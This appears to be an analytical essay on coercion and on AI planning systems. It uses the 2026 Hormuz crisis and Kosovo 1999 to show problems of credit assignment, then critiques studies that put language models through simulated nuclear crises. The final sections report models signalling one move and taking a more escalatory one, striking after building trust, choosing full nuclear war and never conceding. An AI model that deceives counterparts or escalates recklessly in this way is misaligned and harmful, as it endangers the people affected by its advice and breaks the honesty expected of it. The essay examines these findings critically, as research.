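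*Trump lacks courage to admit defeat; Hormuz Strait to remain closed*, from the Iranian news site Tabnak, lists Iran's conditions. Iran wants the war to end on all fronts and the United States to lift the blockade and sanctions, release frozen assets, pay compensation, guarantee that there will be no further attacks, and recognize Iran's authority over the strait. The guarantee bears directly on q. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026, so its leaders had good reason to think that a deal would not protect them for long. Trump's statement made this problem worse if Tehran took it literally, because Iran can't comply if the United States no longer wants anything from it.

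Iran was using coercion too. It was attacking ships to cause enough harm that Washington would end the blockade, and it faced the same problem of judging whether its opponent was about to give in.

### Whether the campaign succeeded

The White House's claim of success is strongest for Iran's navy, because sinking ships did not require Iran's cooperation. But in the same document, the White House also claimed that the campaign gave Trump "maximum leverage" in the coming negotiations. That was a prediction about Iran's behaviour, and eight months later Iran had not made the concessions it implied.

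On 10 April, FDD's Long War Journal judged that American forces had badly damaged Iran's military but had not destroyed the capabilities they set out to destroy, and that completely destroying them had probably never been realistic. It also warned against judging success by totals of sorties, strikes or losses alone. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, has long favoured a hard line on Iran, so political hostility to the campaign is unlikely to explain the journal's doubts.

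In July, Chatham House gave a harsher assessment, arguing that the war had failed to bring down the regime, decisively weaken its military or make it give in politically. Iran's positions on uranium enrichment, missiles and its allies had barely changed, and it had added control of the strait to its list of core interests. If that is right, the campaign raised v at least in part. The military part of this argument is less certain than the political part because it relies largely on Iran's continued ability to launch attacks, and Chatham House acknowledged that there was no reliable public estimate of the remaining stockpile.

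These judgements also came before the economic campaign had much time to work. Iran began the war with 136 million barrels of oil stored outside the region, which let it keep selling to China during the blockade. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount* reports that this reserve has run out and that, because China pays after a delay, Iran's oil revenue could fall to zero as soon as mid-December. Iran was still drawing on the reserve in August, so its endurance then did not prove that the blockade had failed.

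More hardship may still not produce a concession. Azizi, also quoted in the Daily Sabah article, said that Iran might risk escalation rather than wait until it was weaker, much as Japan did when it lost its oil supply in 1941. The inequality compares only compliance with continued resistance, so a planner using it would miss this danger unless escalation were added as a third choice.

Trump also answered the critics by claiming, on 12 November, that Washington had already secured Iran's money and the strait (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump says US no longer needs Iran deal*). Securing the strait would turn a coercive aim into one that force could achieve, since ships under American escort do not need Iran's permission. But the escorts were a partial and expensive substitute for Iran's consent. They got much of the oil out, but Iranian attacks continued, 26 seafarers had died since the war began, and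 freight costs to Asia had risen more than fivefold, to as much as $37 a barrel.

By early December, the United States had achieved much of what it could through destruction, but it had not secured a lasting concession on any aim that required Iran's agreement.

### Looking for signs of Iran's will

Negotiating moves can be hard to interpret, even though they seem the most direct evidence of a change of mind. *Пробив*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, describes how Iran first proposed a seven-day timetable for reopening the strait, then cut it to two days at the mediators' suggestion. In November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that even two hours might be enough. Iran's terms did not change, even though the shorter timetables look like rapid movement towards a deal. In every version, the United States had to meet its commitments first.

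Leaders' statements are available immediately but often contradict each other. In mid-September, *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (The National, 2026) reported both Iran's dismissal of talks and Trump's claim that Iran wanted an agreement "quickly and badly". Nine days later, news broke that both sides were negotiating in New York. In December, Trump said he did not want an agreement on the same day that a Qatari official said communications among all parties were continuing. A planner that relied on either government's statements would have had to reverse its assessment several times.

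Apparent splits in the leadership are just as ambiguous. On 4 December Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called for a peaceful solution while Revolutionary Guards officials threatened wider naval operations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026) noted that Pezeshkian had given no sign of dropping Iran's conditions. He and the Guards may have agreed on terms but disagreed about tone, or divided the roles between them. One person can also send both messages, as when Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, threatened to stop all Gulf oil exports on 1 December and offered to cooperate on regional security on 3 December.

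Progress measured by shipping depends on what one counts, even though shipping looks like a more objective measure. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported in mid-November that traffic through the strait was about 65 percent below its pre-war level, while Gulf oil exports in October had been only 26 percent below theirs. Part of the difference comes from pipelines that bypass the strait and carry about a third of the region's oil. The traffic figure also includes ships that sailed with their tracking systems off. The US military, one of the two sides in the war, reported those voyages, and the British monitoring office that published the total could not verify them.

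Estimates of oil exports differ too. Ghaddar and Adomaitis report in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November* that one tracking company put crude and condensate exports for most of November at 14.4 million barrels a day, and another put them at 16.1 million. Tankers were hiding their movements to avoid attack, which made later revisions more likely.

More fundamentally, oil exports can recover without any change in Iran's will, because every tanker that gets through under escort adds to the total. The number of attacks on ships reflects Iran's decisions more directly. Kommersant's *Экспорт нефти из стран Персидского залива в ноябре* gives 16 attacks in August, 14 in September, 37 in October and 33 in November. The small fall in September, when talks were under way, could easily have been chance. The jump in October might mean that Iran was confident, or that the blockade was hurting Iran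 enough to force it to act. A planner would need to know which before it could judge whether the pressure was working.

Intercepted messages could in principle show what leaders say in private. But intercepts about a settlement would normally stay secret, so outsiders cannot check how a government has interpreted them. The messages may also come from people other than the leaders. Iran had delegated authority to local commanders, whose messages might show what they planned to attack that night but not what the leadership would accept in negotiations.

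| Measure | What it can show | How late it arrives | How Iran could distort it | How the United States or the planner could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating moves | Which terms Iran might accept | Weeks or months, and mediators may delay or soften it | Change the timetable and keep the terms | Count every meeting as progress, or ask for something trivial |
| Leaders' statements | What leaders want their audiences to hear | Minutes, though the decision behind them may be old or not yet made | Sound defiant in public and flexible in private, or the reverse | Announce that Iran is desperate, then treat the announcement as evidence |
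| Intercepted messages | Private orders, doubts and disagreements | Hours to weeks, after translation and checking | Plant false messages, or send the real ones by courier | Select the messages that suit the current plan |
| Shipping through Hormuz | How far Iran is restricting trade, and how well others get around it | Days for ships, weeks for reliable oil totals | Let some ships through, or pause attacks during talks | Escort more ships and count the extra traffic as an Iranian concession |
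| Elite splits | Whether some leaders want to settle | Months, and often clear only after someone loses power | Stage a disagreement to win better terms | Treat a difference in tone as a split |

A fast measure is useful only if a government that was giving way would behave differently from one that was not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner puts the chance that Iran is ready to settle at 30 percent. A government ready to settle would shorten its timetable 60 percent of the time, and a determined one 50 percent of the time, since it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Seeing the shorter timetable should raise the planner's estimate only to 34 percent. If Iran instead sent its enriched uranium abroad, which a government ready to settle might do 20 percent of the time and a determined one 1 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 percent. But such a move might come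 months later than the next speech, and a planner that had to report progress every week would probably have relied on the speech.

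## Explaining a concession afterwards: Kosovo 1999

In 1999 Serbia made the kind of concession that Washington could not get from Iran, and scholars have disagreed ever since about why. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority. Serbian troops and police were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla force that wanted independence. Serbia belonged to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose president, Slobodan Milosevic, had risen to power by promoting Serbian control of the province.

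### The campaign and the settlement

In February and March 1999 Western governments put a peace plan to Serbian and Kosovo Albanian negotiators at Rambouillet, near Paris. Milosevic refused to sign, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. NATO and Milosevic each expected the other to give up. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force, reports that many allied leaders thought a few days of bombing would be enough. Milosevic thought that Russian pressure, civilian deaths and lost pilots would force NATO to stop. According to Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016), a long campaign seemed out of proportion to NATO's aim, because NATO wanted no more than autonomy for Kosovo's Albanians and had even promised to disarm the Kosovo Liberation Army.

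The bombing lasted 78 days. NATO flew about 38,000 sorties, about 10,500 of them strike sorties. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, estimate that roughly 30 percent of sorties were directed at Serbian forces. NATO began with a very restricted list of strike targets. On 29 March, a few days into the campaign, it added bridges and refineries, and it later added television stations and the headquarters of Milosevic's party. On 24 May it disabled the national power grid. According to Yugoslav reports, the bombing damaged 36 factories, 24 bridges and 12 railway stations.

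Meanwhile, Serbian forces were driving the Albanians out of Kosovo. About 950,000 people fled the province and almost 600,000 more lost their homes but stayed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *A Tantalizing Success*.

On 2 June the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, and a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milosevic accepted them the next day. Military officers then negotiated the details of the withdrawal until 9 June, and the bombing stopped on 10 June. The terms differed from those he had refused in March:

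| | Rambouillet | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian forces in Kosovo | A small number could stay | All had to leave |
| NATO's access | All of Yugoslavia | Kosovo only |
| Kosovo's future | A referendum might help to decide it | No mention of a referendum |
| Civilian oversight | Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe | United Nations |

Analysts still dispute how much of the Serbian army the bombing destroyed. In June the Pentagon claimed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. A NATO review in September lowered these figures to 93, 153 and 389. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that an unpublished Air Force count had verified only 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces, though Serbian crews had had time to tow damaged vehicles away. Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) defended NATO's data and noted that Serbian commanders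 had reputations to protect when they said their army was unbeaten. The dispute may not matter much for explaining the concession, because Hosmer found that even if every hit in NATO's review had destroyed its target, Yugoslavia would have lost only a small part of its armour and artillery.

### What might have moved Milosevic

Economic damage is the most obvious candidate explanation for Milosevic's concession. Estimates of the repair bill ran to tens of billions of dollars, and the government had no foreign reserves. The bombing wrecked factories owned by Milosevic's associates and put many of his working-class supporters out of work. Lake (2009) argued in *The Limits of Coercive Airpower* that Milosevic could reject NATO's terms until discontent among his own supporters made his position untenable.

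The weakness of this explanation is that nobody seemed about to overthrow Milosevic. Byman and Waxman saw growing discontent but no sign that the public or the army was ready to rebel, and crowds had come out to support him when the bombing began. Conceding also would not repair the damage already done, so that damage could matter only by changing what he feared next or what he would lose by retreating. Hosmer made a good case for the second effect. In March, Milosevic might have lost office if he had given up Kosovo without a fight. By June, after weeks of air-raid alarms, much of the public wanted a settlement and even the radical nationalists did not demonstrate against it, which means that the bombing had lowered v in the inequality.

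Hosmer nevertheless gave most weight to the threat of further bombing. Milosevic said that if he had rejected terms Russia supported, NATO would have used the refusal to justify "even more massive bombing". Other Serbian officials said similar things. They apparently expected NATO to destroy every remaining bridge, power station and factory. A long power cut would have threatened heating in 75 percent of Serbian homes that winter. NATO's commanders, by contrast, thought their governments were holding them back.

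This evidence comes largely from the people who gave in, and a leader who has lost a province has good reason to say he was saving lives from an irresistible enemy. Hosmer had no authoritative Serbian documents and called any conclusions about Milosevic's motives "somewhat speculative". The Air Force, which paid for the study, also had an interest in its conclusions.

Others give more credit to the prospect of an invasion. NATO had sent about 25,000 troops to Albania and Macedonia, and the United States was strengthening roads there to carry heavy vehicles. President Clinton was due to discuss ground options with his generals on the day Milosevic came to terms. Serbian forces had also dug in along the likely invasion routes. But France and Germany openly opposed a ground war, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lessons Drawn and Quartered* notes that by most estimates an invasion required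 100,000 to 200,000 troops and several months. The political scientist Andrew Stigler argued a few years after the war that the threat to invade was empty and that air power deserved the credit. Byman and Waxman had in effect already answered this argument by saying that an unlikely invasion could still affect Milosevic. The bombing made an invasion easier for NATO and more dangerous for him, so even a small rise in its probability could matter.

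There is strong evidence that Russia's change of position contributed to Milosevic's concession, because he had relied on Moscow and its envoy came to Belgrade with NATO's demands. But the change is hard to treat as a separate cause. Hosmer attributed it partly to NATO's persistence and partly to Moscow's apparent belief that an invasion was coming. The invasion threat could therefore have contributed through Moscow even if it never frightened Milosevic.

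The case that the KLA brought about the concession is the weakest. The KLA's offensive in the last weeks of the war drew Serbian troops into the open, and on 7 June B-52 bombers caught a group of them on a plain and may have killed several hundred. But Belgrade had been exploring a settlement through Russia since mid-May, and the KLA never opened a supply corridor from Albania. Milosevic's commander in Kosovo also apparently kept sending him optimistic reports.

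Finally, Milosevic may have settled because NATO offered better terms. He told Serbs that the United Nations now guaranteed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and that independence for Kosovo was a closed issue. However, the final terms were harsher on troop withdrawals than the Rambouillet plan, and most of Kosovo's Serbs soon began to flee. The changes therefore explain his public justification for retreating better than his decision to retreat.

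Pape's theory of denial fits Kosovo awkwardly. In *The True Worth of Air Power*, Pape (2004) argued that air power still wins wars by hitting troops in the field, and most effectively when ground forces hold those troops in place. In Kosovo most of the Serbian army survived, and the only ground force fighting it was the KLA. Explaining Milosevic's concession by denial therefore means giving the KLA or the invasion threat more credit than the evidence easily supports. Byman and Waxman thought Pape's argument held up well in one respect, since lightly armed men were enough to empty a village and destroying tanks therefore could not defeat Milosevic's strategy.

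### Credit assignment

Software that learns from results also has to work out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment. A program learning chess can replay a position with one move changed, but nobody can rerun 1999 with Russia still on Serbia's side.

This example applies three of the pressures, using invented numbers. Before the pressures, Milosevic puts p at 0.5, q at 0.1 and H at 80. The threat of heavier bombing raises H to 120. Russia's withdrawal of support raises p to 0.7, because nobody is left to restrain NATO. Softer terms lower v by 15. Nobody knows what Kosovo was worth to Milosevic, so the table uses two starting values of v.

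| Pressures present | Harm that compliance avoids | Decision if v starts at 75 | Decision if v starts at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | refuses | refuses |
| Heavier bombing | 48 | refuses | concedes |
| Loss of Russia | 48 | refuses | concedes |
| Softer terms | 32 | refuses | concedes |
| Heavier bombing and loss of Russia | 72 | refuses | concedes |
| Heavier bombing and softer terms | 48 | refuses | concedes |
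| Loss of Russia and softer terms | 48 | refuses | concedes |
| All three | 72 | concedes | concedes |

The concession requires all three pressures if v starts at 75, but any one of them is enough if v starts at 45. The historical record covers only the top and bottom rows, where the two columns agree. A planner rewarded for the concession would therefore receive the same reward in both cases and learn nothing about which pressure to repeat.

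If each pressure is either present or absent, and adding a pressure never turns a concession into a refusal, 18 rules fit those two rows.

A learning program has to divide credit among actions, and a common shortcut is to give more to recent ones. Suppose an action loses 5 percent of its remaining credit for each day that passes before the reward. If the concession came on 3 June, the attack on the power grid keeps 60 percent of its credit and the first night's bombing keeps 3 percent. The B-52 strike of 7 June gets none because it came after the concession. But Byman and Waxman date the capitulation to 9 June, when the officers finished their talks. Recording that date instead would give the B-52 strike 90 percent, more than the grid attack, and teach the planner to bomb troops in the open.

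Dividing credit among types of target by the number of weapons used on each would be no better. NATO used the vast majority of its weapons on purely military targets, but Hosmer judges that these attacks probably produced little of the pressure to settle.

A more careful method, the Shapley value, averages what each pressure adds over every order in which the pressures could have arrived. It gives each of the three one third of the credit in both columns of the table. That division may be fair, but it is useless as advice, because in one case the coercer needed all three pressures and in the other it could have done without two of them.

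In a game, the program could solve the problem by leaving out one action at random and checking whether the reward disappears. Doing this in a war could relax the pressure on a government that was about to give in, or kill people with strikes that contributed nothing.

Milosevic's refusals provide some information that his concession doesn't. In late April he was still refusing after weeks of attacks on bridges and refineries, while he could still hope for Russian help, so bombing at that level was not enough by itself. This doesn't show whether the heavier bombing of late May would have been enough, but it rules out some explanations. A planner should therefore keep a dated record of every refusal and the pressures in force at the time, as well as the final result.

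### What archives, comparisons and simulations can settle

Opened archives can show what a leader knew and when. A record of Milosevic's meetings in May 1999 might reveal whether he took the invasion threat seriously, and if he never discussed it, its direct influence would look small. Archives can also add a cause nobody had listed, as Dobrynin's cable did for the missiles in Turkey. They cannot show what Milosevic would have decided if Russia had stood by him, and he may not have known that himself. Interviews have the same limit. Byman and Waxman quote General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, on why the Serbs withdrew: "You'll have to ask Milosevic, and he'll never tell you." Milosevic, the main witness, died in 2006 while on trial in The Hague.

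Comparison with other cases can, in principle, supply some of the missing rows, but even cases involving the same leader can differ in more than the threat. *Sending Credible Signals* points out that NATO's threats persuaded Milosevic to let international monitors into Kosovo in October 1998, but that even clearer threats failed to move him a few months later. By then the demand had grown from unarmed monitors to NATO troops, so v had changed too.

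Bosnia in 1995 shows how a comparison can mislead. NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs while Croat and Muslim armies were advancing against them, and the Serbs agreed to negotiate. Byman and Waxman suggest that this success may have made policymakers too confident that Milosevic would back down quickly under air attack. If so, policymakers made a credit assignment error by giving too little credit to the armies on the ground, which had no counterpart in Kosovo.

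Hosmer compared six conflicts in which bombing, or the threat of it, helped produce a settlement: Japan in 1945, Korea in 1953, Vietnam in 1973, Iraq in 1991, Bosnia in 1995 and Serbia in 1999. In each, he found that the enemy's leaders expected stalemate or defeat on the battlefield, did not expect better terms, had no effective defence against the bombing, and thought that future damage would be worse for them than conceding. The pattern is plausible, but all six cases ended in a settlement, so selection effects could explain some of it. Because the four conditions always occurred together, the comparison also cannot show whether three would have been enough. Six pressures that can each be present or absent have 64 possible combinations, many more than the number of comparable wars.

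Researchers can get more observations by dividing one war into shorter periods. In *Bombing to Bargain?*, Allen and Vincent (2011) asked why it took 78 days of bombing to win concessions from Milosevic, and identified the intensity of the bombing, its duration and mediation as important predictors. This approach has the advantage of holding the leader and the country constant. But the bombing and the diplomacy both intensified towards the end, and mediators may have worked harder because they saw signs that Belgrade was ready to talk. If so, mediation would predict the concession partly because the prospect of a concession had encouraged mediation.

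Simulations can fill in every row, but only from the designers' assumptions. In the example above, any starting value of v between 32 and 87 reproduces the real war, in which Milosevic refused and later conceded. If the designers treat all those values as equally likely, he still concedes in 56 percent of simulated wars without the loss of Russia, and in 73 percent without the softer terms. If they are convinced that losing Kosovo threatened his hold on power, and allow only those values above 65, he never concedes without the loss of Russia, and he concedes in 32 percent of simulated wars without the softer terms.

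Such a simulation is still useful for finding out which unknown matters most. Here it is v, so an analyst with limited time should look for evidence of how much Milosevic thought he would lose by retreating, and spend less time on the number of tanks. The designers could also require the model to reproduce his agreement in October 1998 and his refusals the following spring, which would eliminate some values.

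### Training on other people's verdicts

A planner's designers could avoid these problems by using historians' conclusions as training data. Each past campaign would come with a label saying whether it succeeded and why. For Kosovo, the lesson would depend on whose label they used:

| Source of the label | What gets the credit | What the planner would learn to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hosmer | Damage to infrastructure and fear of much worse | Threats against power stations and factories |
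| Byman and Waxman | Fear of unrest, the invasion threat and Serbia's isolation, with air power contributing to all three | Combinations of pressure |
| Stigler | Air power, without a credible invasion threat | Bombing without preparing an army |
| Lake | Discontent among Milosevic's supporters | Long campaigns that wear down a leader's base |
| Pape's general theory | Strikes on troops that a ground force holds in place | Joint operations with an army |

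Labels also omit the cautions in the original explanation. Hosmer thought that heavy attacks on Belgrade at the outset might have backfired by "killing the hostage", since leaders who have already lost most of what they value have less reason to give in. A planner that learned only "attacks on infrastructure worked" could easily recommend carrying out all such attacks on the first night.

The labels would also reflect institutional interests. After the war, a retired general at the Association of the US Army credited the settlement to the KLA and to an Army helicopter force that never fought. General Michael Short, who ran the bombing for the Air Force, called it a victory for air power and said NATO had got all its Rambouillet terms, although NATO had dropped the referendum and its right of access to the rest of Yugoslavia. If one service publishes more than another, its version will appear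 more often in the literature used to train a language model.

Using several labels for each campaign would help, because the planner could treat them as rival models of the adversary. A plan that works under all of them is probably safer than one that depends on a single author being right. But it is also likely to include every form of pressure that any author has credited with the concession, so the planner would tend to recommend the largest campaign available.

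Even the simplest part of the label, whether the campaign succeeded, is problematic. Byman and Waxman objected to marking coercion as either a success or a failure, partly because a threat that makes the target behave worse then gets the same mark as one that has no effect. NATO began bombing in part to deter further attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. It failed to deter them, but it later compelled the Serbian forces to leave. A planner trained only on the label "success" would have no reason to avoid a campaign in which most of the people it was meant to protect lost their homes before the target gave in.

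## Testing a planner in simulated crises

An evaluator can run a planner through the same invented crisis hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, which is impossible with a real crisis such as Kosovo. These tests can show whether the planner carries out its threats, leaves a target alone once the target complies, and gives the same advice when asked twice, but not whether a real government would give in.

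Most such tests so far have used general language models. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in war games, and Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of Rivera's models escalated suddenly, in rare cases to nuclear use, and Lamparth's could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

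### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

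On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a signal to announce and an action to take. The two did not have to match. It chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. Returning all forces to their starting positions scored 0, a full-scale conventional assault 80, an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" 125, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, and full nuclear war 1,000.

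Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn, so a threat could influence only later turns. Payne also added accidents, which gave any action at 125 or above on the ladder a 5 to 15 percent chance of jumping one to three steps up. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

### What the models said and did

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
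|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| Average error in forecasting the rival, in points | 97 | 85 | 149 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 11% | 6% | 8% |

Payne describes Claude as a calculating deceiver that built trust when little was at stake and broke it later. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when they scored below 200. Above 200, 60 to 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced.

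Part of this contrast may come from the scale. Payne counted a match whenever the action fell within 50 points of the signal, and the lower steps are only about 10 points apart. A model could signal military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still be counted as honest. Among the options that use nuclear weapons, neighbouring steps are more than 100 points apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Accidents also happen only at nuclear levels and only push actions upwards, which would increase the contrast if the counts include them.

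One of Payne's main examples of deception has this problem. In a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then struck on turn 19, with a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000. Payne argues that it had exploited its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 had chosen the action it announced, an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", and an accident raised that to full nuclear war.

On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55 points. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate on average, but it still made a large mistake near the end of one game. On turn 11 of 12, when it was close to total victory, it took an unfulfilled nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign that its rival's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

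No model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating option they chose was sending their forces back to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time.

Nuclear moves also seldom made a rival pull back. The rival de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives a rate of 18 percent in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, in another. He does not give a rate for conventional moves, so the figures cannot show that nuclear moves worked worse than conventional ones.

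Simulated crises are a poor measure of deterrence. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and found that 27 percent led the rival to de-escalate. He grouped rivals that carried on as before with those that escalated. But if one side warns that it will answer a nuclear strike, and the other continues its conventional attack without using nuclear weapons, the warning may have worked.

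The deadline results are the most striking, though they rest on few games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. The opponents also differed, with three of the four games without a deadline against Claude and five of the eight with one against Gemini, the weakest player overall. But the reversal also appears against Claude alone, which beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's three wins in those six games would all fall in the games with a deadline only one time in 20.

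Even in the games without a deadline, the models had information that play would stop at turn 40. In one of these games, Claude announced on turn 40 that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened GPT-5.2's cities.

### What the rules rewarded

Territory decided the winner, and the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, whether or not the other side agreed. By Schelling's definition, this is closer to brute force than to coercion, even when the winning move was a threat. Payne concludes that nuclear escalation worked mainly as "compellence" because it gained territory without making rivals back down. This is the same confusion of brute force with coercion that Biddle found in a draft of American doctrine.

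These rules also affect how to interpret the models' never conceding. A side that conceded widened the gap, lost more territory and got nothing in return, because a game could not end in a settlement, only in total victory, surrender, mutual destruction or running out of turns. The models could not see the scores, so the rules may not fully explain why they never offered even a symbolic gesture in about 650 choices. But they did see territory change hands after each turn, and they read in several scenarios that backing down would set off a cascade of defections or challenges. A real leader who believed the same things might not have conceded either.

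The game barely penalized nuclear disaster. It ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win outright, and play stopped before the other side could retaliate. In Powell's model, a state limits its risk because a disaster would inflict a loss, D. For a side facing defeat on the last turn of Payne's game, D was close to zero, so a desperate escalation was the best move available. Payne suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 restrained until the deadline overcame it, though he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The game's rules could produce much the same pattern without any effect from safety training.

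Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with other changes to the text. He did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. In one of the four deadline scenarios, he told models that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. GPT-5.2 may therefore have changed partly in response to instructions that made nuclear use sound necessary.

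Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. In both accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower option, scored at 725 in one case and 950 in the other, and the simulator raised it to 1,000, the score for full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's choices were still extreme, but an evaluator should record what the planner chose separately from what the simulator did. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on turn 4 of the scenario that promised survival to whoever struck first. The accidents were also informative about assurance, because there were 46 in total and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended.

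The study's most quoted figure is 95 percent, or 20 of the 21 games. Payne first uses it for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as minor as the announcement scored at 125. Later he uses it for games with tactical nuclear use, defined as anything at 450 or above. Both statements may be true, but the range above 450 also includes a threat against cities (850) and a final warning (950), neither of which requires using a weapon. The figure is therefore better evidence of nuclear threats by both sides in nearly every game than of nuclear use in nearly every game.

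The models differed in how far they escalated. In the scenario about an alliance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond the announcement scored at 125, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Both games used the same scoring, so it cannot explain the difference. No human group played the same game, so the results cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would have been under these rules.

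### Known endings and cheap talk

A much simpler experiment isolated the effect of a known ending. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model choose between attacking and doing nothing for up to ten rounds. The game ended at the first attack. The outcomes, from best to worst, were attacking a peaceful rival, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. He ran 20 games for each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) under each of four conditions.

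| Condition | Games that ended in war, out of 80 | Wars that began in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 (65%) | 51 |
| Three players, unknown length | 65 (81%) | 59 |
| Two players, told there are exactly ten rounds | 80 (100%) | 60 |
| Two players, unknown length, able to send messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 |

Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 games of unknown length, but telling the players the length was enough to produce war in all 20 other games. Some models explained this by reasoning backwards from the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect and so both players should attack. Each player then expects to be attacked in the last round whatever it does, so it has no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

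This differs from what happened in Payne's deadline games, half of which ended within two turns of the deadline. It also differs from an ultimatum, because the players in Chupilkin's game know when consequences will stop, while the target of an ultimatum knows when punishment will begin. A campaign simulator with a fixed final day has the same feature as Chupilkin's game, so a planner might learn to save its most reckless move for that day. Designers could avoid this by hiding or varying the final day, and by counting what happens afterwards.

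Letting players exchange non-binding messages reduced the share of games that ended in war by 22.5 percentage points. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity, and the models did use the messages to make pledges and propose rules. One GPT-5 player promised to announce any attack a round in advance. But players could read a message only in the round after it was sent, and all but one of the wars in this condition began in round 1. Almost all of the reduction therefore happened before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the models were more willing to try peace when they knew they would be able to talk, or perhaps a prompt that mentioned communication sounded more cooperative.

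Messages made little visible difference after the first round. Of the games that got that far, one of the 29 without messages later ended in war, as did one of the 47 with them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that talk alone can make a threat or promise believable. It is better evidence that the same models can be peaceful in one setting and warlike in another, which makes the failure to use concessions in Payne's study look less like a fixed trait. But neither player in Chupilkin's game demanded anything or could concede part of a dispute, so the game offers little evidence of how a model would negotiate a withdrawal.

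### Advice that changes when someone asks again

Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of running whole crises. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes and acquiring nuclear weapons. They varied the country that the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that increased the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers, and the results were unfavourable to the models. The study is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, which is developing Thunderforge and so has a commercial interest in military AI.

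In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These results differ greatly from Payne's, but the two can't be compared directly because a model that answers one question has no rival to respond to, no territory to lose and no earlier threat to follow through on.

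All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of prompts, and those prompts accounted for 78 percent of its nuclear answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. It also recommended no escalation most often.

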